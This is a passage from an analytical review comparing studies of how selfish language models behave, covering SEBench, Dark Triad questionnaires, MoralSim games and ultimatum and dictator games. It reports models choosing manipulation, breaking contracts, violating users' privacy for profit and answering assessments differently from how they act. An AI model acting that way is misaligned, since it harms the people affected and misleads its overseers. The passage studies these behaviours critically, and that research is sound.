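| Score compared with SER | r, all nine models | r, seven open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Truthfulness | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Jailbreak success | 0.53 | 0.03 |

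The links between SER and both truthfulness and jailbreaks disappear when the two proprietary models, Gemini and GLM, are excluded. These models have the highest SERs, the highest jailbreak success rates (47% and 33%), and two of the three lowest truthfulness scores. The links may reflect a general difference in safety training, or another feature the two models share, rather than a connection between selfishness and these failures.

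Llama strongly affects the jailbreak figures because only 3 of the 350 prompts succeeded against it, although its SER is close to average. Leaving out Llama alone raises the correlation to 0.73, but this again depends on Gemini and GLM, because the other six models all have success rates between 22% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama's training protects it from outside attacks without making it resist a tempting reward. Llama also has the second-lowest truthfulness score, which they attribute to its preference for manipulation. However, a model may also choose the false answer to a factual question because it doesn't know the correct one.

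Toxicity may not be the most robust link, even though it is just as strong among the open-weight models. Those models' toxicity scores are all between 0.043 and 0.065, compared with 0.170 for GLM and 0.180 for Gemini. In the earlier data, from 2025, the correlation was 0.80 for all seven models but only 0.07 for the five open-weight ones. The three Qwen models have low toxicity but SERs of 69% to 76%, so a toxicity test would not have identified them as selfish.

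### The Dark Triad

The Dark Triad consists of three personality traits: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for gain), narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Psychologists often measure it with the Short Dark Triad (SD3), a questionnaire of 27 statements. Zhang and colleagues gave the SD3 to all nine models and averaged the three trait scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

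| Model | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Total | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.22 | 4.33 | 3.44 | 4.00 | 88.64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.22 | 3.70 | 76.39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.00 | 3.89 | 2.78 | 3.56 | 70.11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.67 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 69.33% |
| GLM-4.5-Flash | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.64 | 80.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 3.44 | 1.11 | 2.44 | 63.18% |
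| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.44 | 3.11 | 1.67 | 2.41 | 59.77% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.11 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 2.08 | 65.45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.44 | 2.11 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 38.18% |

To calculate the correlation, let x be a model's total and y its SER, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all the models:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation across the nine models is 74.6 / √(5.53 × 1647.3), or 0.78. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is lowest on both measures, contributes half of the 74.6. Without it the correlation is 32.4 / √(3.74 × 649.8), or 0.66. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95 with all nine models and from about −0.1 to 0.93 with eight, which includes zero. Both intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the three DeepSeek models and three Qwen models were six independent cases.

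A straight line fitted to the nine data points predicts an SER of 65% for GLM from its questionnaire score, 16 points below its actual rate. Llama's SER is also higher than predicted, by 8 points, and those of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B are 7 to 8 points lower. The two Qwen models therefore describe themselves as darker than their choices suggest, while GLM and Llama describe themselves as less dark.

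Llama's scores on the separate traits explain part of its position. It has the lowest narcissism score and the lowest rate of unfair allocation, but a middling Machiavellianism score and the highest rate of persuasion. This fits the design of SEBench, because Zhang and colleagues derived unfair allocation from narcissistic entitlement and persuasion from Machiavellianism. Across all nine models, however, narcissism correlates strongly with unfair allocation (0.86), while Machiavellianism correlates only weakly with persuasion (0.11). The forced choice may hide a link between Machiavellianism and persuasion, because a Machiavellian model can express the trait through other options, such as distorting information.

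The overall correlation is also less surprising because the two tests have a common origin. The SD3 tests whether a model agrees with statements about exploiting people, and SEBench tests whether it would pick an option that exploits them. Training a model to avoid bad-sounding answers would lower both scores, regardless of how the model behaved in a real task.

The nine university students who answered the adapted scenarios also completed the SD3, and those with higher Dark Triad scores tended to choose more self-serving options. Zhang and colleagues also report that the students' scores are distributed much like the models'. Some of this resemblance is automatic, because both sets are z-scores and so have the same average and spread. With nine people, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The study is too small to show that the same mechanism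 operates in people and models.

### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Larger comparisons of models have found a weaker link between self-description and behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) gave 24 models a 15-item questionnaire about altruism and 17 scenarios with one selfish and one generous option. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. The correlation between the two measures was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. That interval overlaps with the one for SEBench, so the two results may not conflict. Grok-4-fast had the largest gap, rating itself 89% altruistic but choosing the generous option in 56% of cases, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more generous than its self-rating implied. Average generosity ranged from 60% for Meta's models to 70% for Anthropic's,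 but the differences between developers were not statistically significant. The scenarios were framed as advice to a friend, which is a weaker test of self-interest than a choice that benefits the model's own role.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues matched questionnaire and behaviour much more closely. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, asked 25 models for free-text advice, and used another model to classify the replies. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in dilemmas that divided human judges. A model's self-rating often failed to predict how its behaviour ranked against that of the other models. The traits tested were empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness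 and impulsiveness, so the results do not bear directly on selfishness, but they do show that a self-rating can mislead even when the test covers the same behaviour.

Other researchers have looked for consistency within a single model by varying the instructions and sampling settings and checking whether the conditions that raise a trait score also change behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 models, using general personality questionnaires and tasks measuring risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please). About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those went in the direction found in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B, one of the SEBench models, was the only one that clearly did better than chance. Telling a model to be agreeable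 greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

The choice of questionnaire explains some of these failures. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as a card game, then had them do it in the same conversation. Outside the bias task, the average correlation between stated intentions and behavior was 0.40, about as high as in people. General personality questions predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias, which depends less on the immediate prompt. The SD3 falls between these two types of questionnaire. Its statements are general, but they concern manipulation and entitlement, which are much closer to SEBench's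 options than a trait such as openness is.

Dark Triad scores also depend on the situation in which a model answers. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 2.5, first with an assurance that the answers were private and then as part of an assessment. The study avoided the SD3 because it assumes that respondents have stable inner states and can observe them. It instead used about 1,000 short scenarios per trait, with the options in random order. Most models gave less Machiavellian and narcissistic answers when the assessment was for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and more when it was for a leadership post that involved harming employees. An explicit instruction to appear ruthless raised both traits by more than 70 percentage points in most models. SEBench also puts the model in a job with something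 to gain, so a model's SD3 score from a neutral conversation may differ from the score it would get in that role.

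## MoralSim: breaking a promise or a rule for profit in repeated games

MoralSim repeats one decision every month, shows the model what its earlier choices earned, and offers only one way to misbehave, whereas SEBench gives a model a single decision with six kinds of misconduct to choose from. Backmann and colleagues ran MoralSim on nine models. The proprietary models cooperated more than twice as often as the open-weight ones, which reverses the order of the two groups on SEBench.

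### Thirty-two versions of two games

The test uses the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each for two players and each told in four ways. One telling is neutral. In the other three, the profitable move breaks a promise or harms outsiders:

- **Contract:** John and his business partner Kate have signed an agreement to report their monthly earnings truthfully and share them. John gains by reporting less.
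- **Privacy:** John and Kate run rival AI companies. John gains by violating users' privacy or by paying too little into a fund that protects it.
- **Green production:** John and Kate sell competing household cleaners that they advertise as environmentally safe. John gains by cutting the cost of making his safe.

The model plays John. Kate is a fixed program that either always cooperates or always defects. Half of the versions add a survival threshold, meaning John goes bankrupt if he ends any month with less than 20. Two games, each told four ways, with two opponents and two survival conditions, make 32 versions. Each model played every version five times with different random seeds, for 160 runs per model. The morality score is the share of months in which the model cooperates. In the public goods game, it is instead the share of the required amount that the model pays in.

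The earlier example of the privacy dilemma had 100 users, but the number changes each month. With M users, John's profit is M/2 if both companies respect privacy, 3M/4 if only he violates it, M/4 if only Kate does, and 30 if both do. In a month with 88 users, he therefore gets 22 fewer users by respecting privacy if Kate also respects it, and 8 fewer if she violates it. Kate never retaliates or reforms, so after a few months the model has little reason to think that cooperating now will raise its profit later.

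The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when M is between 60 and 120, because in a smaller market both companies would do better if they both violated privacy. If Kate violates privacy and John does not, he goes bankrupt in any month with fewer than 80 users, but if he violates it too, he is always left with 30.

In all three moral settings of the public goods game, the players split exactly what they paid in equally, so the multiplier a in the formula given earlier is 1, when it should be larger than 1 as in the standard game. If John pays in 93 and Kate nothing, each receives 46.5 and John has lost 46.5. Contributing can't make the pair richer and can only keep a promise, protect users or make a product safe, so a contribution is better evidence of attention to the moral content than it would be in the standard game.

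### The scores

The first two score columns below are the published averages. The last two split the moral average by game, using the published score for each version.

| Model | Weights | Neutral | Moral settings | Moral, prisoner's dilemma | Moral, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | 32.8% | 76.3% | 57% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 20.1% | 68.1% | 50% | 86% |
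| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Proprietary | 34.0% | 55.8% | 38% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 19.9% | 48.7% | 24% | 73% |
| o3-mini | Proprietary | 20.1% | 46.9% | 16% | 77% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (preview) | Proprietary | 17.8% | 30.1% | 5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 5.6% | 22.7% | 13% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 0.7% | 15.3% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B | Open | 0.0% | 7.9% | 1% | 15% |
| **Mean, proprietary** | | 25.0% | 55.4% | 33% | 77% |
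| **Mean, open-weight** | | 6.6% | 23.7% | 10% | 38% |

Proprietary and open-weight models differ by 32 points in the moral settings. More than half of that gap, 18 points, is already present in the neutral games, which don't mention a contract or a user's privacy. Moral wording raises the proprietary models' scores by 30 points on average and the open-weight models' by 17.

The models' scores divide more cleanly by the developer's country than by whether their weights are open. All six American models score above all three Chinese ones, with averages of 54% and 15%. Llama, the one American open-weight model, scores higher than two proprietary models, o3-mini and Gemini. Reasoning also confounds the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B, at the bottom of the table, reason at length by default, while the two GPT-4o models at the top do not, although the prompts told every model to think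 step by step.

The choice of models also helps to explain why the SEBench and MoralSim results conflict. Gemini-2.5-Flash is the only proprietary model in both. It had the highest rate of selfish choices in SEBench and the lowest morality score of the proprietary models in MoralSim. The two GPT-4o models and Claude, which raise the proprietary average in MoralSim the most, were not in SEBench.

### What moved the scores within a model

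Averaging the published scores over all nine models, in the moral settings only, gives the size of each influence:

| Condition | Mean morality score |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma / public goods game | 23% / 60% |
| Privacy / green production / contract | 33% / 39% / 52% |
| Kate always defects / always cooperates | 33% / 50% |
| With / without survival threshold | 36% / 47% |

The choice of game matters more than the difference between open-weight and proprietary models. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the public goods game allows partial contributions, which count towards the score, while the prisoner's dilemma has to spell out the unethical move as an option, which may make it look legitimate. If only full contributions count, GPT-4o's score drops markedly, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama hardly change.

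The contract setting supports the second reason. When Kate was honest and there was no survival threshold, all nine models reported at least 98% of their earnings in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same promise and honest partner, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini never reported truthfully. The incentive to cheat was no greater there, because reporting nothing raises John's income by half in either game if both partners earn the same. But the public goods prompt requires a figure for John's earnings, so cheating means making up a false one, while the prisoner's dilemma prompt lists "Report zero earnings" as option 2.

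The effect of moral wording depends on the game in the same way. Compared with the neutral version, it raised the average score by 40 points in the public goods game but by only 9 in the prisoner's dilemma. The contract setting also scored higher than green production almost entirely because of the public goods game, where it led by 25 points, compared with less than 2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

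An experiment with newer models found effects of similar size in the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms. The largest difference in cooperation between two descriptions was 19 points for GPT-5.2, 9 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed by 9 points, but that result was not statistically significant. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that the moral description most consistently raised cooperation.

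Survival risk lowered the average for eight of the nine models and left DeepSeek-V3 almost unchanged. o3-mini's score fell from 62% to 32%. When Claude played the privacy dilemma against a Kate who respected privacy, it did the same in every month without the threshold but in under 2% of months with it. Respecting privacy against that opponent would bankrupt John only in a month with fewer than 40 users, so Claude's behaviour changed far more than was needed to keep John from bankruptcy. In one contract run, however, Kate had reported nothing for three months, and Claude worked out that an honest report of 39 would probably leave John with 19.5, just under the threshold. It still reported 39, reasoning that John had signed the contract.

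Most models cooperated less with an opponent who always defected, and Claude's score fell furthest, from 79% to 32%. In the privacy dilemma without a survival threshold, GPT-4o did the opposite, respecting privacy in 40% of months when Kate respected it and in 75% when she violated it. GPT-4o-mini, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 changed in the same direction as GPT-4o. This fits the costs worked out above, since respecting privacy costs less when the rival violates it, but a player who reciprocates cooperation would be expected to do the reverse.

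### How predictable each model was

To compare these influences, Backmann and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict each model's score from the test conditions. They shuffled the values of one condition at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The type of game mattered most for Gemini (62% of the total importance), Llama (53%), o3-mini (36%) and DeepSeek-R1 (31%). The contract setting mattered most for Qwen (41%), DeepSeek-V3 (39%), GPT-4o-mini (35%) and GPT-4o (27%). The opponent mattered most only for Claude (37%).

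R-squared measures how much of the variation such predictions capture, with 1 for all of it and 0 for none. It was 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1 but only 0.26 for Llama, whose confidence interval includes zero. Llama often behaved differently in repeated runs of the same version. In the public goods game, its contributions typically had a standard deviation of 35 to 45 points between seeds. Its average of 48.7% therefore combines runs of nearly full cooperation with runs of almost none, and predicts poorly what Llama will do in any one run.

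Rewording the prompts had little effect. Backmann and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of two versions of the test, then ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on them. Morality scores changed by 1.8 points on average. However, this check was easy to pass because most of the original scores were at or near the ends of the scale. Both models had scored 100% on one version, and DeepSeek-R1 had scored under 2% on the other. Only GPT-4o's 75% on that second version had much room to move both up and down.

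Other changes in presentation can greatly affect cooperation. Ye and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-5.2 the same description of a strategic player, once as prose and once as a bulleted list. Cooperation fell from 98% with prose to 23% with the list. DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation rate changed by at most 8 percentage points across the formats tested. MoralSim used one format throughout, and nobody has checked whether another would change its ranking.

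### Selfish play or a literal reading of the payoffs

MoralSim states payoffs but no goal, so a model has to decide what John wants. In one privacy run, GPT-4o calculated the four payoffs, saw that violating privacy earned more whatever Kate did, and chose it "to maximize potential profit". It may have been solving a textbook exercise, as with the bare games discussed earlier. The users lose their privacy either way, but whether the model was solving an exercise or seeking profit affects what it is likely to do when the payoffs are less clearly laid out.

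There is good evidence that showing models numerical payoffs encourages selfish play. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shares two authors with MoralSim, tested 15 models on high-stakes stories such as a negotiation over autonomous weapons. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories with conflicting incentives lowered the share of socially best choices by 10.6 points on average. When given only the numbers of a prisoner's dilemma, without a story, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time.

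Model families react very differently to seeing payoffs, which could create differences in MoralSim scores. In GT-HarmBench, adding the payoffs lowered the scores of the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B by 15 to 30 points but barely affected GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both of which do fairly well in MoralSim. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, found a similar contrast among four small open-weight models playing an environmental policy game. In scenarios where polluting had the highest payoff, the two Qwen models reached the selfish equilibrium in 65% to 90% of cases, but only when the prompt included the payoff table and did not describe their character's motives. Llama's behavior hardly changed under any condition. In MoralSim, the character John has a job title and visible payoffs but no described motives, which is close to the conditions that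 made the Qwen models selfish.

A literal reading can't be the whole explanation, though. In the GT-HarmBench stories without any numbers, Qwen3 30B made the cooperative choice in 13% of the prisoner's dilemmas and DeepSeek V3.2 in 8%, although those stories still describe in words which outcome is best for the player. In MoralSim's public goods game, Qwen paid almost nothing towards privacy or green production even though the prompt named the amount required, but it reported its earnings honestly to an honest partner. Qwen seems to treat lying about a figure differently from underpaying, which neither general selfishness nor a purely mathematical reading would predict.

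High scores are ambiguous too. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated at much the same rate when the payoffs of a game changed, which looks more like habit than a response to the payoffs. But GPT-4o's score in MoralSim rose from 20% to 68% when the story became a moral one, so any such habit depends on the wording. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) points out that a move in a game reflects planning and beliefs about the opponent as well as preferences. A model may cooperate because it misjudges the other player, or look selfish because it considers only the current round.

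Stating a goal would help separate these explanations, and model families would probably respond differently. In the public goods games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude remained cooperative even when the prompt described it as selfish, whereas GPT-4o behaved as described. An instruction to maximise profit might therefore lower GPT-4o's MoralSim score much more than Claude's.

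### Newer models

Backmann and colleagues released MoralSim as a preprint in May 2025, and at the end of that year the bibliography dblp listed no conference or journal version. GT-HarmBench is the most similar test of later models. Like MoralSim, it measures how often a model gives up its own advantage for a better joint result, but the scores are not directly comparable because GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas are single decisions in which each model plays a copy of itself.

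On those dilemmas the ten proprietary models average 50% and the five open-weight ones 42%, a gap of 8 points compared with 32 in MoralSim. All the American models scored above the Chinese ones in MoralSim, but here Grok 4.1 Fast has the lowest score, 2%, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 9%, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2. Claude 4.5 Opus scores 98%, and Llama 3.3 70B scores 84%, higher than every proprietary model except Claude 4.5 Opus. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its social results.

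The order of the families is more stable than the gap between the groups. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama are in the upper part of both rankings, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen are in the lower part. OpenAI's newer models have moved towards the middle. GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.1 scored 44%, compared with 79% for GPT-4o on the same dilemmas.

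## Dividing money: ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The game has almost no story, whereas SEBench and MoralSim place the selfish choice in a story about a job or a company. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested one proprietary model and five open-weight ones on this game. The proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, made by far the lowest offers. This is only weak support for the SEBench ranking, which it seems to match, because the open-weight models also differed from GPT-5 mini in size and in how they ran, and most models' offers depended heavily on whom they were playing for.

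### Six models, one of them proprietary

Araujo and Uhlig varied the stake ($10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000), whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. They ran each of the 16 combinations at least 50 times, starting afresh each time. The opponents were imaginary and nobody received any money. In separate prompts, the models named the smallest share they would accept as responder.

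| Model | Weights | Parameters | Average offer | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Proprietary | Not published | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 27 billion | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Open | 32 billion | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 70 billion | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 7 billion | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 3 billion | 67.9% | 36.3% |

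People usually offer 40% to 50% of the money. The open-weight models offer 46% on average, 39 percentage points more than GPT-5 mini, but they differ from each other by up to 45 points. Because GPT-5 mini is the only proprietary model, the data can't separate the effect of private weights from the effect of its other characteristics.

Other proprietary models behave differently. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and all five offered between 30% and 47%. If Araujo and Uhlig had picked one of these, their proprietary model would have been in the middle of the table.

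Size is a confound, since the two most generous models are also the two smallest. Evidence from a public goods game suggests that size can matter a great deal, but not in a consistent direction. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters contributed everything in the final round, the 14-billion model contributed half, and the 32-billion model contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion. Assuming that larger models keep more is therefore not a valid way to correct for size.

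The models also ran under different conditions. Araujo and Uhlig reached GPT-5 mini through OpenAI's API and ran the other five on a consumer laptop. Their copy of Gemma was compressed to 4 bits, so each weight was rounded to one of sixteen values. Llama 3.3 70B was probably compressed too, because at the usual 16 bits per weight it would need about 140 gigabytes of memory, more than laptops normally have. However, Araujo and Uhlig label only Gemma as compressed.

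*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that compressing a model can change many of its individual answers while leaving its overall accuracy the same. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), some audits find that compressed models refuse fewer requests, while others find little change or more refusals, so each compressed copy needs to be compared with its original. Araujo and Uhlig report no such comparison, and the effect of compression on these offers is unknown.

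The family labels are also uncertain, because the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the answers of its much larger R1. Its 33% could reflect either developer's work.

### Playing for itself or for a client

The averages above do not show the largest effect in the experiment. Araujo and Uhlig fitted a regression that estimates each model's offer from the stake and the two players. The table gives the estimates for a stake of about $300, halfway between $10 and $10,000 on a logarithmic scale.

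| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising a person, against an AI | Advising a person, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 20% | 43% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30% | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 73% | 3% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 83% | 61% | 63% |

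Llama 3.3 70B changes the most. In the table, its offer to another AI falls from 94% when it plays for itself to 3% when it advises a person. A simpler version of the regression, which assumes that having a client changes the offer equally against both kinds of opponent, gives a fall from about 92% to about 20% with a $10 stake. Llama's overall average of 44%, which looks similar to what people offer, comes from mixing offers of nearly everything with offers of very little.

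A benchmark that tested only the first situation would rank Llama 3.3 70B as the most generous of the six models, and one that tested only the third would rank it as the second most selfish. How selfish a model is therefore depends on whom it acts for. It is also debatable whether the low offers are selfish, since the money Llama protects belongs to its client, and a company that sends a model to negotiate would probably consider such offers loyal.

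The table also weakens the case against GPT-5 mini. In three of the four situations, an open-weight model's offer is within about 2 points of GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini offers far less than the rest only when the models play for themselves against another AI.

The answer form may have caused some of the very high offers. The prompt gave the model $10 "to distribute", and the form had one field for the amount to keep and another for the amount to "distribute". A model that copied the $10 into the second field would appear to give everything away. This can't explain all the generosity, because many of the models' written reasons support a large offer.

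The size of the stake also affected offers, although a player who cares only about proportions should offer the same share of any sum. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes a field experiment in India in which people offered 24% of 20 rupees but 12% of 20,000. Most of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested also offered a smaller share of a larger sum. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the average offer by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 13 for Llama 3.2 3B. It raised Gemma's average offer by 6 points and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged.

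These averages again combine opposite reactions. Against a person, Llama 3.3 70B lowered its offer by about 27 points per tenfold increase in the stakes when it played for itself, but raised it by about 11 when it advised someone. When Gemma advised a person playing against an AI, its offer rose from roughly nothing at $10 to roughly 86% at $10,000. These results are hard to explain by a stable preference, whether selfish or generous.

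### When a low offer is a forecast

A short calculation shows how much a selfish proposer's offer can depend on the forecast of acceptance. If x is the share offered and p(x) is the probability that the responder accepts it, the proposer's expected share is

expected share = (1 − x) × p(x)

A selfish proposer's offer depends on what it believes the other player will accept. Suppose it believes that people accept 10% with probability 0.4, 30% with probability 0.8, and 50% always. The proposer's expected shares are then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% and 50%, so it offers 30%. Against an opponent who is certain to accept anything, the same equally selfish proposer offers 1% and expects to keep 99%.

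GPT-5 mini's low offers fit the second forecast. One of its written reasons was that "since the responder is rational, they should accept any amount > 0". This would be correct against a copy of itself, because GPT-5 mini accepts almost anything as responder, but it is a mistake against people. If a person rejects any offer below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, GPT-5 mini playing for itself loses about 60% of what it could have earned, so a selfish player with a better forecast would have offered more.

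Fear of rejection may also explain the very generous offers, as Araujo and Uhlig conclude in a revised abstract. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to make sure of getting something. But this makes little sense as a calculation. As responder, Llama 3.3 70B accepts about 10% of the money on average, yet it offers another AI nearly everything, giving up 96% of what it could have earned. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer.

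### Taking away the right to refuse

The recipient in the dictator game can't reject the split, so comparing a model's gifts there with its ultimatum offers should show how much of its generosity depends on the threat of rejection. Polachek and colleagues made this comparison with ten models and five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The figures below are simple averages over the five stakes.

| Model | Weights | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
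|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Proprietary | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 41% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | Proprietary | 35% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Proprietary | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Proprietary | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 0% | 4% |

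Claude Opus 4.1 behaved as a strategic player would, giving almost nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, and considerably more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. Four other models also offered more in the ultimatum game. The remaining five gave more in the dictator game, and no prediction about what recipients would accept can explain that. Polachek and colleagues suggest that these five failed to tell the two games apart.

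In this experiment the only open-weight model is the most selfish dictator, while the nine proprietary ones average 28%. The only proprietary model Araujo and Uhlig tested was the most selfish proposer. Each result depends on which single model represents its group, so one model is not enough to represent a group.

DeepSeek-R1 may also have offered zero simply because it followed the instructions, which state that a proposer should offer as little as possible in order to leave with as much money as possible. Polachek and colleagues adapted these instructions from the Indian experiment, whose designers wanted to elicit low offers. Wording affected other models' offers too. The prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and repeating this near the end raised ultimatum offers by an estimated 30 points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Claude Opus, but lowered Claude Sonnet's by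 7.

Two of the model names are also doubtful, because the technical identifiers that Polachek and colleagues list for "Opus 4.1" and "GPT-5.1" belong to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

### The Federal Reserve study

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in the dictator game for *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. All ten have public weights, because the researchers excluded proprietary models, whose results they considered too hard to reproduce. The study therefore shows how much open-weight models differ from each other, but not how they compare with proprietary ones. The researchers described the game in three ways: they asked the model to advise "Player A", addressed it directly as the player, or told it to take the role of Player A. The table gives the estimated share offered when they did not ask the model for reasons.

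| Model | Advising Player A | Addressed as the player | Taking the role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
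| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

In the dictator game, Llama 4 Scout gave away nearly half of its own money and almost none of a client's, much as Llama 3.3 70B did in the ultimatum game. The two Mistral Small models also gave away less of a client's money than of their own. Recipients in the dictator game cannot reject an offer, so fear of rejection is not needed to explain why some models guard a client's money more closely than their own. Phi 4 and OLMo 2, however, offered about half in every version.

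Gemma 3 gave nothing in any of them. This suggests that its fairly low offers in Araujo and Uhlig's study were not caused only by 4-bit compression, although Cook and colleagues do not say whether they compressed their copy.

The size of the stake made almost no difference in this study, but the description of the game did. When Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The researchers suggest that this happened partly because the new description stopped the models from drawing on research about these games.

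That recall is a problem for the dictator game as a test. In Cook and colleagues' version, the recipient could reject the offer, but the proposer then kept the whole sum. Phi 4 nevertheless justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept such offers, which would matter only in the ultimatum game. The dictator game removes the ambiguity about whether an offer reflects a forecast of the recipient's response only if the model responds to the dictator game's rules.

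### Benevolent dictators

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) is a more balanced comparison, with one model from each of eight developers. Four are proprietary (Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) and four are open-weight (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x7B). Each model answered ten neutral wordings of the task ten times under each condition.

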